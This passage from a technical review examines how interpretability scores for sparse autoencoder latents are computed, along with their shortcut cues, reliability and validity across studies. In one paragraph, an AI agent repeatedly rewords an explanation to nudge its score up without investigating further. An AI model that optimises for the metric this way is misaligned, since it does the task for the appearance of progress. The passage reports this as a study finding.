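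Chen also proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let $P_+(m)$ and $P_-(m)$ be the shares of activating and silent texts whose marks have some property m, such as a particular count. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|P_+(m) - P_-(m)\right|$$

and a rule that uses only this property has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

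Suppose half of the activating texts have one mark, 40% have two and 10% have four, while every silent text has four. Then TV is ½(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.9, and the limit is 0.95. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches this limit because it accepts 90% of activating texts and rejects all silent texts. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero and every rule based only on the number of marks scores exactly 0.5. A benchmark can therefore remove the cue by drawing the number of marks for silent texts from the same distribution as for activating texts.

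Simulation tests have a different weakness, the position of the peak. Neuronpedia's stored texts for the GPT-2 SAE are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. If all other tokens are silent, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

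where π is the share of tokens in the central position, here 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the central activations divided by their mean. With 20 texts that have equal peaks and five silent ones, κ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.89. Nothing in the formula depends on the explanation. Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores for these latents, however, so this result is a warning to anyone who reuses the texts and not a correction to published scores. Its newer Gemma runs use 127-token texts with the peak anywhere, and there the same prediction scores 0.003.

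OpenAI's simulation data have a third cue because they mix strongly activating texts with random ones. For example, if two texts of two tokens each have activations (0, 4) and (0, 0), a predictor given only each text's average would output (2, 2) and (0, 0). These predictions correlate at 0.58 with the true activations, although they don't distinguish the active token from the inactive one beside it. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this "sequence-mean oracle" averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

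The oracle uses the true activations, so it is a ceiling for predictions that are constant within each text and not a rule that a judge could follow. But OpenAI's files also list each neuron's five strongest texts first, and predicting 1 for those and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not see that order. Nor is it wrong to give an explanation credit for identifying which texts activate a neuron. The difficulty is that one pooled correlation mixes this credit with credit for finding the right token. Chen separates them:

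$$r = \eta\hat\eta\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The oracle's score, η, is the share of the true variation that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta$ is the same share for the predictions. The split can change how a comparison looks. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, beat GPT-4's simulations by 0.037 on these neurons, but 0.027 of that lead came from the term for differences between texts.

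### Whether judges use the cues

A cue that a rule can exploit may not influence a judge. A judge that only counted marks would have scored about 0.97 on Neuronpedia's runs, far above the judges' actual score of 0.84.

Chen examined the two judges used in almost all of the stored GPT-2 runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Neither judge accepted activating texts less often when they had as many marks as the silent texts. The missing central mark may not explain all of Gemini's 24-point difference, because texts with an off-centre peak could be harder to judge. But that would explain the gap between the judges only if such texts were much harder for Gemini than for Llama.

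A cleaner test changes the marks and keeps everything else the same. Chen gave each silent text the marks of an activating text of the same length, which reduced the score of the count rule to 0.499 and that of the central-token rule to 0.494. The score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash by then, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028, although a quarter of its responses were in a format that the scoring code could not read. Neither result suggests that the judge's score had depended on the marks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had seemed to respond to them, could not be tested.

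Swapping explanations between latents shows more directly that Jev's and Llama 3.1 8B's scores depend on the explanation. Chen cut new 64-token texts from web pages, with the peak at a random position, for 49 of the GPT-2 latents. Jev's simulation score fell from 0.331 with the right explanations to 0.013 with explanations from other latents, and Llama's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. On detection with 50 latents, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504, almost exactly chance.

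Judges trained on flawed items are a greater concern. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's stored texts to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on new latents, while an identical encoder trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the randomly cut texts, the encoder trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

### Whether the cues change comparisons

A cue can distort a comparison between methods only if it raises some methods' scores more than others. That is possible here, because the count rule's score ranged from 0.925 to 0.969 across five SAEs that Chen tested, and some published differences between dictionaries are smaller than that range.

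Chen examined one such difference, in which Gemma 2 9B's SAE with 131,000 latents scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than the one with 16,000. The count rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a judge that relied on the count would have narrowed the published gap rather than creating it. When Llama rescored both SAEs, correcting the marks changed the gap by 0.004, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015. These results do not confirm the published ranking, because with either set of marks Llama scored the larger SAE slightly lower than the smaller one, by an amount that chance could explain.

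Chen also tested whether the position cue reorders latents within a dictionary. Chen decided in advance to conclude that it does if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on randomly cut texts. They did not, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the centre rule and 0.73 for the randomly cut texts. The test's power is unknown. It detected no reordering in any of 200 trials in which Chen planted a position cue in half of the latents, but the planted cue had barely changed the ranking.

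Jev scored lower on the randomly cut texts, 0.331 against 0.478. This seems to be more because the texts were longer than because the cue was removed. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shorter texts raised the score by 0.084 and centring lowered it by 0.006.

Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence about an explanation, and that the published rankings have not been shown to be wrong. The evidence on rankings comes from one pair of dictionaries and 49 latents, so it cannot show that they are right either. For future comparisons Chen recommends four checks:

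1. Report the best explanation-free rule's score next to each judge's score.
2. Cut texts at random positions, and compute activations with the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. Without it, the activations Chen recomputed had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, against 0.98 with it.
3. Give silent texts marks from the same distribution as activating texts.
4. Report the within-text part of simulation scores separately.

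### Explanations that are too broad

A judge can rely entirely on the explanation and still give a high score to a wrong one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how 18 metrics respond when an explanation becomes too narrow or too broad. They used units in vision and language models, and labels marking which inputs fit each unit's concept. They imitated an overly narrow explanation by removing half of the positive labels at random, and an overly broad one by adding as many false positive labels as there were true ones. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test.

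Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, fell for 99% of real units when the explanation was too narrow but for only 54% when it was too broad. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed on the mix of top and random inputs that simulation tests often use.

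Because most units are rarely active, some tests barely penalize an explanation that is too broad. For example, if a latent fires on one text in 1,000, an explanation might fit all of those texts and an equal number of silent ones. A judge following it would accept every active text and wrongly accept about 0.1% of the silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9995. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would be 0.67 because half of the accepted texts are silent. A detection test with 20 random silent texts would have about a 2% chance of including any that the judge wrongly accepts.

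This matters for comparing methods because a decomposition with very specific latents can score almost perfectly with explanations that are more general than the latents. The harder negatives that EleutherAI proposed, taken from texts that activate similar latents, address this weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric separates correct from incorrect explanations for units whose function is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on a random sample averaged 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66.

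### Low scores from poor explanations

A low score does not prove that a latent has no clear meaning, because the explainer may have described it badly. Puri and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but whose explanation is "belt". Texts written to fit that explanation do not activate the unit.

Changing the explanations can change the score as much as changing the decomposition method. SAE latents had a purity of 0.69 with explanations that Puri and colleagues generated, compared with 0.61 for neurons. With Neuronpedia's explanations, the same SAE's latents averaged 0.60, slightly below the neurons.

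Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations by hand. They took the first 50 latents of a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, had Claude Haiku 4.5 explain them through delphi, and judged whether each explanation was accurate, complete, clear in scope and short enough to use. Nineteen of the 50 failed, or 38%:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described input patterns for latents that are better explained by the words they make the model produce.
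- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" when the latent fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a latent that responds to dates and times in formal event announcements.

With 50 latents, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 26% to 52%, and the last three failures concern readability more than accuracy. Even so, a large share of the scored explanations were faulty in some way.

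Better explanations did not raise the scores, however. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to write careful explanations, using tools to test prompts and amplify latents. They also built an AI agent that could run similar experiments. On the 27 latents with all three kinds of explanation, the average scores were:

| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
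|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

One latent fires in the phrases "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The researchers' explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while delphi's explanation mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. The researchers correctly described another latent as anticipating a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55%, while a description of the input scored 85.5%.

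Parkhamchuk and Payne offer their results as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores more than the explanations do. They found that a latent's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier, and explanations covering them need qualifications that confuse the judge. Their examples are at least as consistent with the test failing to recognise a better explanation. If so, a score that stops rising is not evidence that the latent is poor. The same model also wrote delphi's explanations and judged them, which may have raised their scores. In the earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations matched the models' on fuzzing and beat them on simulation, so the large deficit here may be specific to this judge or to the unusually detailed explanations.

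The agent's behaviour also shows how such a test can influence research. It spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation of one latent to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for amplifying latents because what it learned that way did not raise its scores.

### Scores that skip the explanation

If a written explanation introduces its own errors, one solution is to leave it out. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) call a latent interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can describe the pattern in a sentence.

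Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five 32-token texts, four that activate the latent and one that activates other latents but not this one, and must pick out the intruder. Guessing gives 20%. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the score is the average over all ten tenths. Active tokens are marked in the activating texts. In the intruder, random tokens are marked, and the number of marks is the average for the activating texts, rounded down. This removes the large difference in mark counts that Chen found at Neuronpedia, but randomly placed marks could still look different from real activity, and they report no results for a rule that picks the intruder from the marks alone.

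They did the task themselves for 105 latents from four SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Across latents, their accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a rank correlation of 0.83. Paulo and Belrose's 2025 preprint of the same study reported 0.85 with 56 latents. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones.

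A second test adapts embedding scoring by using activating texts in place of the explanation, so it needs only a small embedding model. It measures whether a new activating text $q$ is closer to other activating texts $e^+$ than to silent ones $e^-$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

The same calculation, with the signs reversed, applies to a new silent text. The score is the area under the ROC curve when these differences are used as a classifier.

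Paulo and Belrose then compared these tests with fuzzing and detection on the 105 latents:

| Score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Fuzzing agreed with people about as well as intruder detection did, even though it relies on a written explanation, so faulty explanations did not greatly distort its ranking of latents on these SAEs. Detection was much less reliable. The embedding test uses no explanations itself, but its published result depends on them indirectly. The preprint used an ordinary embedding model, and the correlation was only 0.48. For the published version, Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a model on about 300 latents that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which both rely on explanations.

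The intruder test also gives information that an explanation can hide. In one variant, all five texts activate the latent, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. If each latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, a judge could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. But when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. This supports Parkhamchuk and Payne's observation that weak activations often differ in kind from strong ones.

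Intruder detection can score any unit that has activations, including transcoder latents. Its agreement with fuzzing was 0.83 for latents from a Gemma 2 9B SAE and 0.70 for those from a transcoder variant on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. Because both the model and the method differ, these results are not enough to tell whether relying on explanations puts transcoders at a disadvantage. Running intruder detection and fuzzing on an SAE and a transcoder from the same layer would be a direct test.

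### Whether CE-Bench is independent evidence

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, go further and remove the judge as well. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, with the two stories in a pair describing opposites. In one pair, a supremely powerful computer contrasts with a device that cannot add two numbers. For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent's activity over each story, giving vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$, and computes

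$$\text{score} = \max|V_1 - V_2| + \max|(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}| - 0.25\,S$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs and S is the SAE's sparsity. (The calculation also rescales the differences before taking the maximum.) The first term is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories, and the second if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject.

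The result is repeatable and takes little compute, but it measures something narrower than interpretability. One latent determines each maximum, so the rest of the dictionary could be meaningless without lowering that maximum. A larger dictionary also has more chances to contain an extreme value, which may partly explain the finding that scores rise with width. A latent can respond differently to two stories because of their tone or vocabulary and still be hard for a person to understand.

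To validate the benchmark, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs, which they treated as ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.71, and the two benchmarks agreed on which SAE was better in 77% of pairs. But they had chosen the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on those same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55 and the pairwise agreement was 70%, where chance is 50%. They also defended taking the maximum rather than the mean partly because it agreed better with SAEBench. Another 45 SAEs could not serve as a fresh test because they had no SAEBench scores. The comparison also excluded Matryoshka SAEs, the design ranked highest in SAEBench, for the same reason.

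CE-Bench therefore cannot independently confirm SAEBench's rankings. The untuned correlation of 0.55 is better evidence than 0.71, though it also depends on the choice of the maximum. A metric that agrees with SAEBench would also share any errors in its scores, and Chanin could not check SAEBench's autointerp score against known features. Metrics that agree across very different SAEs may not agree on similar ones. Chanin found that SAEBench's own metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs differed greatly, but only 0.08 when they were variants of one design. Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, alongside other metrics in the final evaluation. Its resemblance to SAEBench is useful for that purpose, but testing whether SAEBench is right would require a score developed without reference to it, such as people's accuracy at intruder detection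 on the same SAEs.

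## How well scores repeat and whether they can rank dictionaries

Scores vary somewhat between runs, even when the judge relies entirely on the explanation, because each run uses a new random sample of texts or latents. A gap between two methods counts as evidence only if it is larger than this variation.

Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random choice of test texts. Validity is the extent to which the score measures what researchers want it to. A score can be reliable without being valid because, as Chanin points out, even an arbitrary function of the latents is reliable if it is repeatable. But a score that mostly reflects chance cannot be valid.

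Two studies from 2026 measured the reliability of autointerp scores differently, and their results appear to disagree. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues mostly tracked the scores of individual latents. They found that arbitrary choices change the scores so much that comparisons between SAE designs may reflect the pipeline rather than the designs. Chanin audited SAEBench and found that its autointerp score, a mean over 1,000 latents, varied by only about half a percent between runs.

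### The intraclass correlation

Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The within-latent variance is how much one latent's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.50 poor.

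With k scores per latent, the simplest estimate is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{M_B - M_W}{M_B + (k-1)M_W}$$

where $M_W$ is the average variance of a latent's own scores and $M_B$ is k times the variance of the latents' averages. The estimate is negative when those averages lie closer together than noise alone would put them.

Suppose three latents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one run and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the next. Then $M_B$ is 0.045, $M_W$ is 0.0033 and the ICC is 0.86. If the scores in the second run are instead 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the ICC is −0.71. But the mean is 0.7 in every run, so a low ICC does not show that the mean is unstable.

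The ICC also depends on how much the latents' true scores differ. If the true scores are nearly the same, a little noise is enough to bring the ICC close to zero.

### Changing one step of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues sampled latents from two BatchTopK SAEs, aiming for about 250 active ones in each experiment. One SAE has 16,384 latents and decomposes Pythia 160M. The other has 65,536 and decomposes Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Gemini Flash judged every explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, while the researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

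- The corpus was the Pile (the mixed text collection used to train the SAEs), the web texts of C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- Each of five random draws took 10 texts from the 100 that most activate the latent.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The explanation appeared in its original wording and in three paraphrases.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
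|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes a latent's simulation or detection score, which suggests that the judge responds to the explanation's meaning. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which could have inflated this result, but the figures for simulation and detection stayed above 0.79 when GPT-4o mini did the paraphrasing.

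Changing the texts has a much larger effect. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation barely changed, the test texts must have caused most of that difference. Similarity between explanations is therefore weak evidence that their scores will agree.

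A low ICC between corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may respond to something that Wikipedia seldom contains. But Van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

They also compared the ten highest-scoring latents from each pair of draws. The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two lists, A and B, as the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear in either:

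$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

where k is the length of each list and N the number of latents to choose from. For ten out of 239 latents, the chance value is 0.021. A lift of 1 therefore means that the lists overlap no more than random ones, and identical lists would have a lift of 47.

The lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus for simulation, and 2.1 and 1.0 for detection. The ten most interpretable latents in one draw would be almost entirely different from the ten in the next. Detection scores in the published examples come in steps of 0.05, so many latents probably tie, and the choice among tied latents is arbitrary.

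### Whether the noise cancels in the mean

Comparisons of methods use mean scores, so noise in individual latents matters less. If the noise is independent across latents, the noise in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of latents. Simulation scores on Pythia had a standard deviation of at most 0.35 within a draw. With 239 latents, the mean should then vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw.

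The means that van der Ben and colleagues report fit this expectation for detection but not for simulation or purity:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
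| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The mean simulation score on Pythia differs by 0.65 between the third and fifth draws, and the scores on Apertus follow nearly the same pattern. The two SAEs belong to different models and share no latents, so choosing texts at random separately for each latent would not produce this match. Something in each draw must have been common to all latents, possibly a random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's list of texts.

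The design of the simulation test may add to the volatility. The prompt published by van der Ben and colleagues produces one number per text, while the original method produces one per token, so each score may be a correlation over only a few numbers.

Adding more latents does not remove a shift that affects all of them. Using the same draw of texts for two methods might remove it from the comparison, if the draw raises or lowers both methods' scores equally. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when someone compares a new score with one from an earlier paper that used different texts.

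Changing the corpus can also shift the mean score. On Pythia, the mean simulation score fell from 0.705 on the Pile to 0.567 on code, while the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Switching the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini had less effect, changing no mean by more than 0.013 on Pythia or 0.037 on Apertus. But these two explainers have similar ability, and a much weaker one lowered fuzzing scores by 0.06 in experiments by Paulo and colleagues.

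### Pipeline against architecture

To compare how the pipeline and the SAE's architecture affect scores, van der Ben and colleagues scored a BatchTopK, a Matryoshka and a ReLU SAE for each model and split the variance in scores among the possible sources. In their main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance for simulation on Pythia and the architecture for less than 7%, while in their detailed results the figures are 50% and 2%. Either way, the pipeline accounts for far more of the variance than the architecture does. In the detailed results, the architecture's share is 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus, where it is 15%.

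The published shares, 2% for architecture and 38% for corpus, understate how much architecture matters when comparing means. On Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three architectures, so architecture changed the mean at least as much as corpus did.

The likely reason is that the corpus share includes changes in individual latents' scores, which Van der Ben and colleagues could measure because they scored the same latents on every corpus. Latents in different SAEs do not correspond to one another, so the architecture share can reflect only differences in mean score. The shares also leave out lasting differences between latents, and they add up to 100% even when every source of variation is small.

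The largest gap between architectures on Pythia was on simulation, where the ReLU SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE by 0.154. Van der Ben and colleagues describe this as a small-to-medium effect, at 0.44 standard deviations of the individual scores. The difference between the two means is still clear. With about 250 latents from each SAE, its standard error would be only about 0.03, so the choice of latents is unlikely to explain it.

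The Apertus results further support their warning. Several of their experiments use the same BatchTopK SAE, corpus and explainer. The mean detection score was 0.694, 0.703 and 0.700 in three of these, but 0.617 in the experiment on explainers. That drop is about as large as the biggest gap they found between architectures on Apertus, 0.082. It could be due to differences in which latents qualified, since requiring ten activating texts per latent removes about half of them.

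The ReLU SAE for Apertus is also much less sparse than the Matryoshka SAE, with about 4,000 active latents per token against 160, but their mean detection scores were nearly the same, at 0.618 and 0.619. Either the two dictionaries are equally easy to explain, or the test is not sensitive enough to show a difference.

### Fuzzing scores close to chance

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every kind of variation. But their mean fuzzing scores are close to chance (0.5), ranging from 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia and from 0.51 to 0.53 on Apertus, so there is little for any measure of reliability to detect. Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 for SAE latents with a different judge and model.

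The difference may come from the test items. Van der Ben and colleagues define fuzzing as distinguishing correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones within activating texts. EleutherAI's first version was similar, and judges failed on it too. Its later version instead used texts that don't activate the feature as negatives.

A judge guessing on ten correct and ten incorrect items would produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.11. The observed standard deviations were between about 0.04 and 0.12, so chance could account for most of the apparent differences between latents. If it does, even a change that should have no effect, such as a paraphrase, would reorder the latents, and the low ICC for paraphrases is weak evidence for van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing depends on wording.

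Guessing doesn't fully explain this, because fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four metrics across draws. But these results provide little evidence about how reliable fuzzing is when judges can do the task.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin measured how reliable scores are for a whole dictionary, which is what matters when comparing dictionaries. Chanin ran six SAEBench measures (autointerp, sparse probing, sae-probes, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) five times each, with different random seeds, on a published JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE was the same each time, so any difference between runs is noise.

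The table gives the mean, the standard deviation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and the smallest gap between two single runs that Chanin considers reliable.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of both rates | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
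| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column follows from a standard test. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the 95% limit uses the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

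$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

For autointerp, this gives 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. The multiple would be 2.77 instead of 3.93 if s were known exactly. Autointerp scores were about as repeatable on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

These results are compatible with very noisy scores for individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which uses the SAEBench pipeline, describes a test of only 14 texts per latent, so a single wrong answer changes a latent's score by 0.07. If the judge is right 84% of the time, chance alone gives one latent's score a standard deviation of

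$$\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / 14} \approx 0.098$$

If the latents' true accuracies also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the ICC is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0096) = 0.40, which is poor on the scale van der Ben and colleagues use. But the mean over 1,000 random latents has a standard deviation of only √0.016/√1000, or 0.004, the same as in Chanin's runs.

So a test can give a consistent mean when repeated but still be poor at choosing the best latents. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking that a metric is stable before using it to compare architectures. A metric passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its lift is at least 2. This requirement is sensible for someone who will study or manipulate the top latents, but it is too strict for comparing means. It could also miss a shift common to all latents if the researcher uses a version of the ICC that ignores such shifts. Repeating the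 whole evaluation and comparing the means is more direct.

The runs behind Chanin's threshold of 0.016 shared a corpus, an explainer and a judge, so it covers only the noise that remains when all three stay the same. It does not apply to scores from two papers with different pipelines.

### Scores during training

In the second test, Chanin checked whether a score rises as an SAE trains and whether it can separate different SAEs. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with k at 50 and 100, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training.

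SCR and TPP often fell during training. With 500 latents removed, both declined for all four SAEs. With the usual 10 removed, SCR still declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone relying on these scores would sometimes choose a less trained SAE. The decline counts against the metrics only if training improves the property they measure. An SAE might get better at reconstruction but worse at isolating a concept, for example through feature absorption. The decline is therefore a reason for concern about the metrics, but stronger evidence has to come from data with known features.

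The other measures generally rose with training but differed in how clearly they separated the SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for autointerp.

If the SAEs' true averages and the jitter both follow normal distributions, a ratio of 1.8 means a single checkpoint identifies the better of two SAEs about 84% of the time. Chanin describes choosing a winner from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for autointerp. But these SAEs differed in both design and sparsity, and most papers compare versions that are much more alike.

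Chanin's next experiment compared more similar dictionaries, using four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step sampled, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant for 300 million tokens from three different random starting points, then split the variance in each score into parts due to the variant, the starting point, and changes between checkpoints.

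| Measure | Variant | Starting point | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, average of both rates | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials and exceeded 10% about once in 50. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%. Four of them measure reconstruction and related basic properties, and the other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL's average. Autointerp's 16% is weak evidence that it distinguishes the variants, and its three sets of runs did not all favour the same one.

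On nine scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different for each of the three starting points. Chanin does not count this as separate evidence, because picking at random would give three different variants 38% of the time.

Nobody knows how much the four variants differ in interpretability. If they are almost equal, a good measure should not separate them. But a paper that reports one run of each variant would still name a winner, and for most of these measures that result would depend more on the random starting point or the checkpoint than on the variant.

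SAEBench's measures also ranked these similar SAE variants very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the first four SAEs. Even within ordinary sparse probing, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Individual correlations are very imprecise with only four SAEs to rank, and measures of different properties need not agree. But the average of 0.08 means that, among these variants, a gain on one SAEBench measure gives almost no reason to expect a gain on another.

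### Scores on data with known features

The third test addresses validity through SynthSAEBench, the artificial data set by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of known feature directions $d_i$ plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b, \qquad c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise. The strength of an active feature varies around a mean $\mu_i$, with spread $\sigma_i$ and random noise $\varepsilon_i$. On average, 34 of the 16,384 features are active at once.

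Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built in three properties that make real activations hard to decompose. First, the features far outnumber the 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Second, some features tend to occur together. Third, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of any parent is active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare.

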